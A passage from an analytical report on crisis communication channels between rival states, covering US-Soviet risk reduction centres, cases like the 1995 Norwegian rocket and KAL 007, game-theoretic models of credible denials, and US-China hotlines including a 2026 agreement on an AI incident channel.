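| 2017 | 1,035 | 1,172 |
| 2018 | 941 | 1,479 |
| 2019 | 854 | 1,514 |
| 2020 | 825 | 1,295 |
| 2021 | 677 | 1,027 |
| 2022 | 891 | 1,182 |

The American centre now also handles work that has little to do with nuclear weapons, such as notices about conventional forces in Europe and the destruction of chemical weapons. The State Department renamed it the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in 2021, and by 2023 it was exchanging messages with more than 50 countries. The Russian centre has also expanded. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Use-Cases of Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications* (2024), it handles notices of missile and space launches under Russia's agreement with China.

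Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that these numbers don't show that the centres made war less likely. Most of the notices reported movements that would not have started a war even if unannounced. The traffic does show that the line works and that the people at each end know what a genuine message looks like. Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite two cases as evidence that this has mattered. American officials used the centres in one of them, and nobody used them in the other.

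### The alert message of 11 September 2001

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five alert levels, as it had in October 1973. Russian officers watching the preparations might have wondered whom they were aimed at.

The direct link between the two militaries was down because of the attack on the Pentagon, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, had the centre send a message to the Russian Defence Ministry. The message announced the move to DEFCON 3 and added, "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations."

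No treaty required this message, and no standard format existed for it. It fell under the clause on good-will messages, which the centres' founders had left optional, yet it is the most important known use of the centres. Like Johnson's message about the Liberty in 1967, it explained a military movement before the other side asked. It was much easier to believe than Johnson's, because anyone in Moscow with a television could see the emergency that Armitage meant.

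The message's effect is less clear. Gottemoeller and Zhukov note that Vladimir Putin was the first national leader to telephone President George W. Bush and offer help, but they do not claim that the message prompted the call. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, later recalled that she also told Putin about the alert by telephone that day. She said he replied that he already knew and that Russia had cancelled an exercise. If so, the Russian leadership received the explanation by at least two routes, and the centre's message may have been a useful duplicate.

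The published account of the message comes from the American centre. It shows what Washington sent, but not who in Moscow read it or whether anyone there had been alarmed. The case is still good evidence for having a second channel, because the attack had cut the link the two militaries would normally have used. The State Department's line was in another building and had a Russian officer at the far end.

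### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket, a Black Brant XII, from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews saw an object that flew much like a Trident, the missile carried by American submarines. Russian planners had considered that an attack might begin with a single missile exploding high above the country to blind its radars.

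Norway had announced the launch. Its foreign ministry did so a month in advance, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The notice reached the Russian Foreign Ministry but not the warning system's crews, for reasons still unknown. One Russian newspaper account says the notice gave the launch site but no time, because the scientists were waiting for suitable weather.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that it "seems fair to assume" the warning would have arrived if Norway and Russia had arranged to send it through the Russian risk reduction centre. This is plausible for the first part of the route, because the centre was already inside the Defence Ministry, so the notice would not have had to pass between ministries, and its officers' job was to forward notices about missiles.

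It is less certain that the notice would then have reached the radar crews, because somebody at the centre would still have had to pass it on. Nobody knows why the original notice went astray, so the same thing might have happened inside the Defence Ministry. A notice without a launch time would also have been of limited use to a crew with minutes to identify a fast-climbing object, although it would have given them an innocent explanation to consider. Weather makes launch times hard to fix in advance, and the four-day window in the 1988 agreement deals with this problem.

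But that agreement did not apply, because Norway was not a party and a research rocket is not a strategic missile. Americans were partners in the launch, so Washington could still have used the existing line to send Moscow a good-will message about it, but apparently nobody did. The lesson that Gottemoeller and Zhukov draw therefore depends on people as well as equipment, because someone has to realise that a scientific experiment could look like an attack, and then think of telling the military as well as the diplomats.

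### Did the rocket nearly start a war?

Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that President Boris Yeltsin and his military leaders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their "nuclear briefcases", the portable terminals that connect them to the nuclear command system. Many Western writers give more alarming accounts, which Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects alongside Russian ones. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control expert, wrote that he believed Yeltsin's senior officers had advised him to launch.

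Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket's path with his generals. The war in Chechnya had damaged the reputation of Russia's armed forces, and the newspaper *Kommersant* immediately suggested that he made the claim to remind the West of his nuclear weapons. In 1997 *Izvestia* described another motive, among the officers who ran the warning system. A rival branch of the forces was trying to take them over, and an alarm let them show the president how much he needed them.

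Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin on the day of the launch. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin a day later. He argues that the Russian system was not built to respond to a single missile, and that the standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. He rated the incident's seriousness at three out of ten. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, thinks the alert did reach the briefcase, but he adds that officers assessed the situation within minutes and that the alert reportedly never reached the crews who would have launched the missiles.

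The sceptics have the better case. Podvig had talked to people with direct knowledge of the system, and he explains what would have had to happen before a launch. The most alarming versions rely on a scene that Yeltsin had an interest in dramatising, or on beliefs about what his officers told him. The sceptics' sources also had interests, since officers seldom volunteer that their system nearly started a nuclear war. Nobody seriously disputes that the radar crews received no warning. A notice through the centre would probably have prevented a false alarm, but there is little reason to think it would have prevented a war.

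### Cyber incidents

In June 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to computer networks. A White House statement reproduced by Russia Matters said the aim was to reduce the chance that "a misunderstood cyber incident could create instability or a crisis". The two governments' computer emergency teams would exchange technical signs of threats to critical systems. The centres would carry messages about incidents, because they were already staffed around the clock. A joint working group was meant to develop this cooperation, but the governments suspended it after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

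The best-known cyber message came in October 2016, when President Barack Obama warned Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election. Russia Matters lists the warning as a use of the leaders' hotline, but according to other accounts, including press reports from the following weeks, it went through the risk reduction centres under the 2013 arrangement.

Whichever line carried it, the message served a different purpose from the one the White House had described in 2013. American intelligence agencies had already publicly accused the Russian government of interfering in the election, so Obama was warning a suspected attacker rather than clearing up a misunderstanding. Russia denied the accusation, and no public evidence shows that the message changed Russia's conduct.

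The American centre can also send cyber notices to members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body of 57 states that includes Russia. Citing an interview with Daniel, Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that the first such notice concerned SolarWinds, an American company whose software updates hackers had altered to break into government and business networks. They date the notice to autumn 2020. It presumably went out around mid-December, when the intrusion became public. Washington did not formally blame Russia's foreign intelligence service until April 2021.

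The victim of an operation sent this notice to a group of states that included the suspect. Such a notice can help other victims protect themselves, and it puts an accusation or a question on record. It is very different from a government reporting that something of its own has gone wrong, and neither government is known to have used the centres to make that kind of report about a cyber incident.

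Cyber notices have also been rare. Daniel counts 26 from 2017 to 2022 under the Russian and OSCE arrangements combined, compared with nearly 13,000 notices under New START. The count does not show whether the two governments had few incidents to discuss or chose not to discuss them. In at least some cases, it seems likelier that they chose not to, because each suspected the other of many of the intrusions and would have had to reveal what it had detected. New START also specified exactly which movements to report, while the published outline of the 2013 arrangement sets no comparable threshold for a cyber incident.

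### What survived the end of New START

The centres kept working after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. New START notices continued at roughly the same rate as before for the rest of that year, even as Putin hinted at using nuclear weapons. The notices could help each side recognise the other's routine missile movements, but they did not address deliberate threats.

Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and stopped sending its regular notices in March. The United States voluntarily kept sending its own until June, hoping to bring Russia back, and then withheld them too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *New START Treaty* lists notices on the status and location of American nuclear forces among the information that Washington cut off.

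Hammer reported that by December 2023 Russia was sending only occasional notices of missile launches. American officials expected it to send less than a tenth as many notices in the year after the suspension as it had in 2019, which would mean fewer than 90 on the New START figures alone. The staff still exchanged test and maintenance messages, and a State Department official thought the Russians shared the American view that the line was worth keeping. A year later, *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC) at the Department* (Gamberini, 2024) still described the American centre as working around the clock on matters including missile launches and cyber incidents.

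New START expired in February 2026, ending a duty to notify that neither side had carried out for more than two years. Both sides must still announce their strategic missile tests under the 1988 agreement, unless one side has since withdrawn from it. The 1988 agreement has no end date, and Russia said when it suspended New START that it would continue to observe the 1988 agreement.

American officials no longer receive regular reports from Russia on where its weapons are, and have to rely more on satellites and other intelligence. Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told Hammer that "we have lost something there". But the duty to give notice of launches outlasted the treaty, which had produced most of the centers' messages, and launch notices are the kind most likely to stop a radar crew from mistaking a test for an attack.

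## Why would a rival believe a message that says it was an accident?

A government would want its rival to hold back whether it had launched an attack or had an accident. It would have a reason to claim an accident in either case, so the claim alone is weak evidence. Under the Cold War agreements, Washington and Moscow could send each other such a message within minutes, but the agreements could not make the recipient believe it.

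### When does talk carry information?

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. A sender who knows something the receiver does not sends a report, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. The sender's reports reveal only the range in which the truth lies. The receiver can learn more when the two sides want similar things.

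An invented example, adapted from a version of the model that Wolitzky (2024) solves for his students in *Cheap Talk*, shows how a rival could believe a rough claim about responsibility but not an exact one. Suppose that a state's responsibility for an incident can lie anywhere from 0, a pure accident, to 1, a planned attack, and that every value is equally likely. The injured state wants to respond in exact proportion, while the responsible state wants a response that is milder by 0.1. The injured state would not believe an exact figure, because the responsible state would always understate it. But the responsible state can credibly say whether its responsibility is above or below 0.7. The injured state then responds at the middle of that range, 0.85 for "above" and 0.35 for "below". A state at exactly 0.7 would like a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so states on either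 side of 0.7 do better by telling the truth.

If the two sides' wishes differ by 0.25 or more, even this vague honesty is no longer possible. The difference is much larger than that for an attacker that wants no response at all. Wolitzky also mentions that the strategist Thomas Schelling saw in 1960 that talk works differently when interests are shared than when they are opposed. After a real accident, an honest explanation serves both governments because neither wants a war, but after an attack their interests conflict. A government that receives a message about an unexplained incident does not know which situation it is in.

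### How much should a denial change the receiver's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to estimate how much a denial should change a government's belief that it was attacked. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a government finds an intrusion in its power network and thinks there is a 0.4 probability that its rival attacked it. An attacker would send a denial with probability 0.8, because a few attackers stay silent or want the credit. An innocent state would send one with probability 0.9.

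Of 100 such cases, 40 would be attacks and 60 would be accidents. The government would receive 86 denials, 32 from attackers and 54 from innocent states. After reading a denial, it should put the probability of an attack at 32/86, or about 0.37, which is only slightly below the 0.40 it started with.

Instead of a bare message, a state could send evidence, such as a recording that the government can compare with its own. Suppose an innocent state can supply this evidence with probability 0.7 and an attacker can fake it with probability 0.1. Of the 100 cases, 42 of the 60 innocent states and 4 of the 40 attackers would produce it, so the probability of an attack falls to 4/46, or about 0.09, when the government receives it.

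| What the government receives | Probability if the rival attacked | Probability if the rival is innocent | Probability of an attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare denial | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| No denial | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
| Evidence that is hard to fake | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| No such evidence | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Evidence that is easy to fake | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.36 |

If attackers can fake the evidence with probability 0.6, it lowers suspicion little more than a bare denial does. At 0.7 it would not lower suspicion at all. A denial lowers suspicion only slightly, but staying silent raises it a good deal. That is a reason to send the message even if it is unlikely to convince anyone.

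The effect of a denial also depends on how often the government thinks this rival denies its attacks. If it believes the rival always does, a denial slightly raises the probability of an attack, to about 0.43. If it believes the rival denies only one attack in five, a denial lowers the probability to about 0.13.

### Signals that cost something

Schelling contrasted talk with moves, from which an opponent can learn something because the person making them gives something up. Robert Jervis, a political scientist, drew a related distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). "Signals" have meaning by convention, and a liar can send them as easily as an honest person. "Indices" are evidence that the receiver trusts because it thinks the sender cannot manipulate them.

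*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or tie their hands with a public commitment that voters at home would punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders who use either kind of signal never bluff, though he admits that real leaders sometimes do. In the experiments reported in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek found that costly signals can improve credibility when the costs are high.

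Fearon was writing about threats and commitments, so his argument needs some adjustment to apply to a claim about a past event. A government could tie its hands by promising to publish its investigation by a fixed date, or sink costs by grounding every aircraft of the type involved. Such a step is persuasive only if an attacker would be less willing to take it. A state that had just gained a lot from an attack might willingly ground its aircraft for a month.

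Most real messages about accidents fall between cheap talk, where a sender can lie freely, and proof, where a sender can withhold information but not falsify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two as the ends of a continuum. A government that gives a false account of an air accident is somewhere in the middle, because the lie may be exposed after a week or only after nine years.

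### Korean Air Lines flight 007

Early on 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 that had strayed over Soviet territory in Kamchatka and Sakhalin on its way from New York to Seoul. Martynov (1992) reviewed the Soviet files for the Russian foreign ministry in *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)*. He records that an American official, Richard Burt, telephoned the Soviet embassy at half past midnight Washington time. Without accusing anyone, Burt said that the aircraft might have entered Soviet airspace by accident and asked whether it had landed there.

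By the time Moscow answered, Washington was saying that a Soviet aircraft had destroyed the airliner. The Soviet account then changed several times.

| Date | What Moscow said |
|---|---|
| 1 September, in private | An unidentified aircraft ignored fighters that tried to guide it to an airfield, then flew on towards the Sea of Japan; a search had found signs of a possible crash |
| 2 September, first press report | The same, without the signs of a crash |
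| 2 September, official statement | Fighters fired warning shots; the aircraft left Soviet airspace and radar lost it about ten minutes later; the flight was a planned act of espionage |
| 6 September, government statement | A fighter carried out an order to "halt the flight"; the pilots could not have known that the aircraft was civilian |

The early versions misled mostly by omission. The aircraft had flown on towards the Sea of Japan, as they said, but they left out the Soviet fighter behind it. According to a Soviet-side account published by the Wilson Center, officials were "reluctant to provide information" at first and wanted to see what the West would say. When Moscow finally admitted the shooting, the American embassy called the statement "much too little and much too late", according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*.

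Yet part of the statement of 6 September was true. American intelligence had concluded by 2 September that the Soviets thought they were chasing an American reconnaissance aircraft, according to letters described in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet*. On 5 September President Reagan nevertheless told the public that no pilot could have taken the airliner for anything but a civilian aircraft. It is unclear whether he had read the intelligence. Moscow's earlier evasions made its honest claim easy to dismiss, but Washington also had a political interest in dismissing it.

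The damage spread to other subjects. On 2 September, Reagan asked what anyone could say about "Soviet credibility" after such lies (Reagan Library, 1983). *Information Memorandum From the Chairman of the Policy Planning Council* (Bosworth) includes a paper by State Department specialists, who expected Moscow to see a need to repair its "negotiating credibility in arms control". A year later, Hamm used the case in *One Year Later* to argue against relying on arms agreements that nobody could verify. Secretary of State George Shultz was still reminding Gorbachev of the airliner in October 1987, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported.

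Nobody can tell how much of the damage to relations came from the false account and how much from the killing of 269 people, and an immediate confession would also have caused outrage. The damage was also limited. Shultz kept his appointment with the Soviet foreign minister that September, and high-level talks resumed by November without an apology or compensation, according to Papers Past's *U.S., Moscow begin talking again*. The false account would have been more dangerous in an emergency. If Moscow had written to Washington about the false missile alarm of 26 September, less than four weeks after the shooting, the message would have come from a government that American officials had just accused of lying.

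The United States also said there had been an accident, a navigational error that took the airliner off course. An American paper in the Reagan Library supported this by listing four recent navigation errors by Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, one of which had taken an aircraft up to 300 kilometres off course. The Soviet government could have checked these in its own airline's records without trusting Washington, but it still maintained in public that the flight was a spying mission. Evidence can make an explanation easier to believe, but a government may still reject it in public.

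### What makes such a message more credible?

Evidence is most useful when the receiver can check it against something the sender does not control. The Aeroflot errors could be checked this way. Moscow claimed to have further proof of American spying but refused to show it, so that claim could not be checked.

A record of honest routine messages gives a rival only limited reason to believe that an incident was an accident. Regular traffic between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers helps each side recognise that a message really comes from the other, but the message can still be a lie. Thousands of accurate notices about missile movements show mainly that a state tells the truth when it would gain little by lying and a satellite might expose the lie. The record is more persuasive if it includes a few messages that the sender would rather not have sent.

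Speed matters because a sender that writes early does not yet know what the receiver has found out, so it cannot adjust its story to fit. Moscow adjusted its story while it waited for Western reactions. An early message is also more likely to be wrong, as Johnson's assurance about the aircraft sent to USS Liberty was, and the receiver may mistake the error for a lie. Taylor and Bean (2022), in *Close Calls*, write that Kosygin took the gap between Johnson's words and Israel's actions in June 1967 as a sign that the Americans meant to deceive him. A sender can reduce this risk by separating what it knows from what it assumes and by promising to correct any errors.

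An embarrassing admission is believable because few governments would invent one. This fits the cheap-talk model, in which a sender who always wants to look less responsible has no reason to exaggerate its guilt. A state's admission that it lost control of its own system is more believable before anyone has traced the system, because the state gives up the chance that nobody ever will. Once investigators have traced it, an attacker would also claim an accident, because that is the best excuse left. The Soviet admission of 6 September earned little credit because it came after Washington had made intercepted recordings of the pilots public.

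### What if the proof is secret?

Releasing proof can reveal how a government gathers intelligence. Japan's prime minister released his country's recordings of the Soviet pilots "at serious cost" to its intelligence agencies, according to *Japan Discloses Soviet Dialogue On Downed Jet*, a newspaper column in the CIA's files. Shultz revealed that the United States routinely listened to Soviet military radio. Soviet commanders could respond by changing their codes or frequencies, which might make the next incident harder to reconstruct. A government with an innocent explanation could reasonably decide that protecting a source matters more than being believed about one incident.

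This objection also changes the arithmetic. Suppose secrecy allows only 30% of innocent states to share their evidence. If attackers can fake such evidence with probability 0.1, receiving it still lowers the probability that the incident was an attack to 0.18. But if no evidence arrives, the probability rises only to 0.46, compared with 0.67 in the earlier example. Legitimate secrecy therefore helps guilty states, because the receiver can no longer infer much from a refusal.

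Moscow used that cover when it said, in a statement Martynov quotes, that it had further information about the flight but would not publish it "for reasons of secrecy". It also had the airliner's flight recorders. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Story on KAL Shootdown Unravels With Transcripts' Release* reports that the head of the KGB advised the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, not to release their contents. The tape suggested that the crew never knew what had hit them, which is hard to reconcile with the story of a spy plane ignoring warnings. The South China Morning Post reports that Gorbachev later assured Western investigators that no such records existed. President Yeltsin released the Soviet reports in October 1992 and gave the recorders to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body, in January 1993.

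A state can show its evidence to a third party that both sides trust, but an inspector who sees only what the state selects may lend credibility to a false account. In the airliner case, Soviet investigators showed some of their material to ICAO's secretary general in November 1983. The Soviet delegation believed that his visit helped to calm ICAO's governing council, and the council's president later told the delegation that many developing countries now saw some basis for the Soviet story. Yet the Soviet leadership was concealing the airliner's recorders. It must have had them before the council debated the case in March 1984, because Andropov, who received the KGB's advice about them, died that February.

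A better arrangement would let the inspector ask for specific records, or have both sides agree before any incident on which records each must keep and which it may black out. A receiver could then treat a missing record as suspicious without demanding everything. Flight recorders work this way, and an AI agent's logs might too. A government can often also choose evidence that reveals less. For example, it can show that a missile test was routine by pointing to an earlier notice of the launch area, without disclosing how the missile performed.

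### How could anyone tell whether such messages work?

Nobody can know how a crisis would have gone without the message, and crises between nuclear powers are too few and too different to compare statistically. Gottemoeller and Zhukov ask whether every risk-reduction measure counts as a success as long as nobody uses a nuclear weapon, a standard that even a hotline nobody answered would meet.

Classification makes the publicly known hotline exchanges an unreliable sample. Taylor and Bean, like most researchers, had to base their study of hotlines on open sources. Governments may keep an awkward exchange secret for decades, while officials have reason to publicise a success. Successes can also be undercounted, because a message that quietly settles a misunderstanding may go unreported.

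Some kinds of evidence can still help show whether a message had an effect. The order of events can rule out a claimed effect, as it did for the idea that the hotline message about USS Liberty stopped the aircraft. Changes in behaviour after a complaint, like those that followed the naval reviews, are stronger evidence than the number of messages. Comparing similar events can also help, but a single pair proves little. The American alert message of 2001 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995, for example, differed in many ways besides the message.

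The best evidence of whether a rival believed a message is a record that the receiving side wrote before the outcome was known. Public statements are a poor substitute. In September 1983, Reagan spoke as if Washington were sure the Soviet pilot had recognised an airliner, though American analysts had concluded almost the opposite three days earlier. The missing evidence for the 1967 and 2001 messages is a Soviet or Russian record of what officers feared before each message arrived and what they did after reading it.

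## Have such channels worked between the United States and China?

Since 1998 the United States and China have set up several channels similar to those in the Cold War agreements. These channels did little in most of the two countries' serious crises, usually because Beijing would not answer. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to add a channel for AI incidents. By late November neither had said publicly what would count as an incident or who would answer.

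### The older channels

| Channel | Nearest US–Soviet counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone link between the two presidents, 1998 | Hotline | Carries speech instead of text, and officials usually arrange calls beforehand |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, January 1998 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Provides for meetings about safety but gives captains no rules |
| Defense Telephone Link, 2008 | Hotline | Connects the two defence ministries, not the leaders |
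| Rules of behaviour for air and sea encounters, 2014, with a section on aircraft added in 2015 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Not legally binding |
| Arrangement for notifying major military activities, 2014 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Voluntary, with no permanently staffed centres |

None of these resembles the Accidents Measures Agreement, so neither government has to tell the other about a nuclear accident or an unidentified object on its radar. China does accept some duties of this kind, since it has agreed with Russia to give notice of missile launches. It also reportedly gave Washington some warning before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, though no agreement required it to.

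Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, compared the US-China arrangements with the US-Soviet ones in a Brookings paper, *Improving Risk Reduction and Crisis Management in US-China Relations*. He found the US-China rules for ships and aircraft less binding, less detailed and less effective than the 1972 agreement they imitate. The rules also leave out China's coast guard and maritime militia, the fishing boats that work for the Chinese military.

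### The Belgrade embassy, 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said it had been aiming at a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location for it. The American and Chinese presidents had a working direct telephone link, then a year old. By the usual account, President Bill Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang would not speak to him until 14 May.

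In June an American envoy, Thomas Pickering, took a detailed explanation to Beijing. He said that analysts had used a flawed method to locate the arms agency, and that the military's databases still showed the embassy at an old address. The Chinese government called this unconvincing. To believe it, Chinese officials had to accept that the world's best-equipped military did not know where an embassy was. Embarrassing admissions are usually easier to believe than flattering ones, but a state with a reputation for competence may find it harder to persuade others that it made a stupid mistake.

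The week of silence did limited harm because neither country's forces were preparing to fight the other's. It would have mattered much more in a crisis like the one in June 1967, when Kosygin set a deadline of hours.

### The collision near Hainan, 2001

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed without permission at a military airfield on Hainan island, where Chinese authorities detained its crew of 24.

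The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers. According to American accounts, he and his staff called the foreign ministry and the military for hours without reaching anyone who would talk to them. About twelve hours passed before a Chinese official discussed the collision with him. American diplomats first saw the crew on 3 April. The crew left China on 12 April, after the US government had written that it was "very sorry" about the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

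Each side blamed the other's pilot, much as the American and Soviet navies had blamed each other after the Walker collisions in 1967. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement was three years old by then, but it only provided for officers to discuss an accident afterwards, which they did at a special meeting in Guam that September. Doshi writes that the United States and China seldom used their crisis lines in 1999, in 2001 or during the dozens of near-misses in the South China Sea since.

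### The calls that went through, 2020–21

General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, had more success. In autumn 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. Milley described what followed to a Senate committee in September 2021. On 30 October 2020 he telephoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the United States was not going to attack. On 31 December the Chinese side asked for another call, and the two men spoke on 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol.

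These calls are the best evidence that a US–China channel can be used for reassurance, and they also show that Beijing has asked for one. But the second call took place eight days after the request, and a civilian US Defense Department official held a preparatory call on 6 January. All the public evidence comes from American sources. It is not known what Li feared before each call or whether he believed what he heard, and he had good reason to wonder whether a general could speak for President Trump.

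Some accounts say that the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice before a call, but this is best treated as unconfirmed. In 2015 the two militaries added an annex on using the link to notify each other of a crisis, which would make little sense if every call required two days' notice. The notice may be a habit rather than a rule, because Chinese officials seem to want time to agree on what they will say. Either way, a two-day delay would make the link nearly useless for an unexplained incident.

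### Cancelled talks and a balloon, 2022–23

Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 August 2022. On 5 August Beijing responded by cancelling talks between regional military commanders, a set of defence policy talks and the meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. American officials said that their Chinese counterparts also left calls from Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin unanswered that week.

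Beijing cancelled the maritime safety meetings while Chinese forces were firing missiles into the waters around Taiwan, which raised the risk of an accident at sea. The meetings resumed only in April 2024, after President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to restore military contacts. The gap lasted twenty months, longer than any comparable gap in the US–Soviet naval reviews.

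In early 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted over Alaska, Canada and the continental United States, apparently without warning from Beijing. On 3 February, after the Americans had raised the matter, Beijing called the flight an accident, saying the wind had blown a civilian airship off course, and expressed regret. Washington said it was a surveillance balloon, and an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February.

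The Pentagon said it asked for a call between Austin and the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, immediately afterwards, and that China refused. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman confirmed the refusal on 9 February, saying that by using force the United States had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation.

China's explanation may have been partly true. Milley said later that year that high winds could have blown the balloon off its intended path, although American officials still regarded it as a spy balloon. Like the Soviet Union after it shot down the Korean airliner, China combined a plausible claim about an error with a doubtful one about purpose, and Washington had little reason to judge the two claims separately.

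### Why doesn't Beijing answer?

Many American officials think China refuses to talk as a way of applying pressure. The events of 2022 support this view, because Beijing listed the cancelled talks among its countermeasures. The ministry's statement about the balloon also supports it. If Washington values a channel more than Beijing does, Beijing can punish Washington by closing it.

Chinese officials give another reason. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, then defence minister Li Shangfu said that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and military aircraft to stay away from other countries' waters and airspace. After the 2001 collision, Beijing likewise demanded that the United States end its reconnaissance flights along the Chinese coast. On this view, safety rules, such as limits on how closely a fighter may approach an American spy plane, would legitimise the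 operations that China wants to stop.

The two explanations are more compatible than they first appear. Doshi notes that China uses dangerous intercepts to deter American operations near its coast by making them riskier. A government using this strategy would lose some of that deterrent effect if encounters became safer, and would gain some by keeping the other side unsure whether anyone will answer the telephone. By 1972 the Soviet navy had less to gain from such risks because its own ships were just as exposed. Doshi thinks that, as China's navy operates more widely, China may come to see the matter the same way.

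Neither explanation accounts for every case. The Belgrade bombing had nothing to do with American patrols near China, and Jiang was refusing an apology. Doshi says China has also made little use of its crisis lines with India and Vietnam, which suggests that part of the problem is within the Chinese system. He mentions the Communist Party's reluctance to let the military manage a crisis. An officer who is not allowed to say anything until the leadership has decided on a position has good reason not to answer the call. The United States has been inconsistent too, and has at times cut off military exchanges itself.

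Chinese commentary on such channels grew warmer in 2026. In Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the military commentator Song Zhongping says that hotlines and risk-management talks between the two militaries would help keep peace in the region. Global Times belongs to the Communist Party, so his view probably reflected official policy. The two militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November under the 1998 maritime agreement. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, over Beijing's objections. Beijing did not cancel the Shanghai meeting this time, though new chip rules are a much smaller provocation than Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

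### How the AI incident channel came about

U.S. and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on a new AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement did not mention incidents.

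On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent suggested each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this alert system as a way to communicate, not as a treaty. The Americans kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, although China wanted to reopen the issue.

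China's account of the meeting did not address the proposal. But Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an "incident line". According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, he wanted to discuss protocols next, so that both sides could agree on the leading dangers, "whether it's uncontrollable agents, whether it's non-state actors".

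Trump and Xi approved the channel at their Washington summit later that week. The White House published the American text, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September Washington time, and the Chinese text followed on 26 September. Each has one sentence on the channel. In the American version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost identical but has "AI" instead of "SI".

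"SI" stands for "super intelligence". Trump prefers the term because, as he told reporters, "artificial means it's fake" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*) and kept writing "artificial intelligence". The difference in wording is probably a matter of taste, since Trump uses the new term for the whole technology. But someone could later argue that an accident with an ordinary commercial model did not involve "super intelligence" and so did not have to go through the channel.

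The two governments also stressed different dangers. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) quotes China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, as saying that the leaders would use the dialogue to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Misuse implies a person who means harm, whereas Bessent had listed uncontrollable agents first.

At the same summit, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", in Xinhua's words. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as "light on details". It is unclear how this memorandum would relate to the AI channel, but an incident involving an uncontrolled military drone could plausibly fall under both.

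### Shenzhen and what remains unsettled

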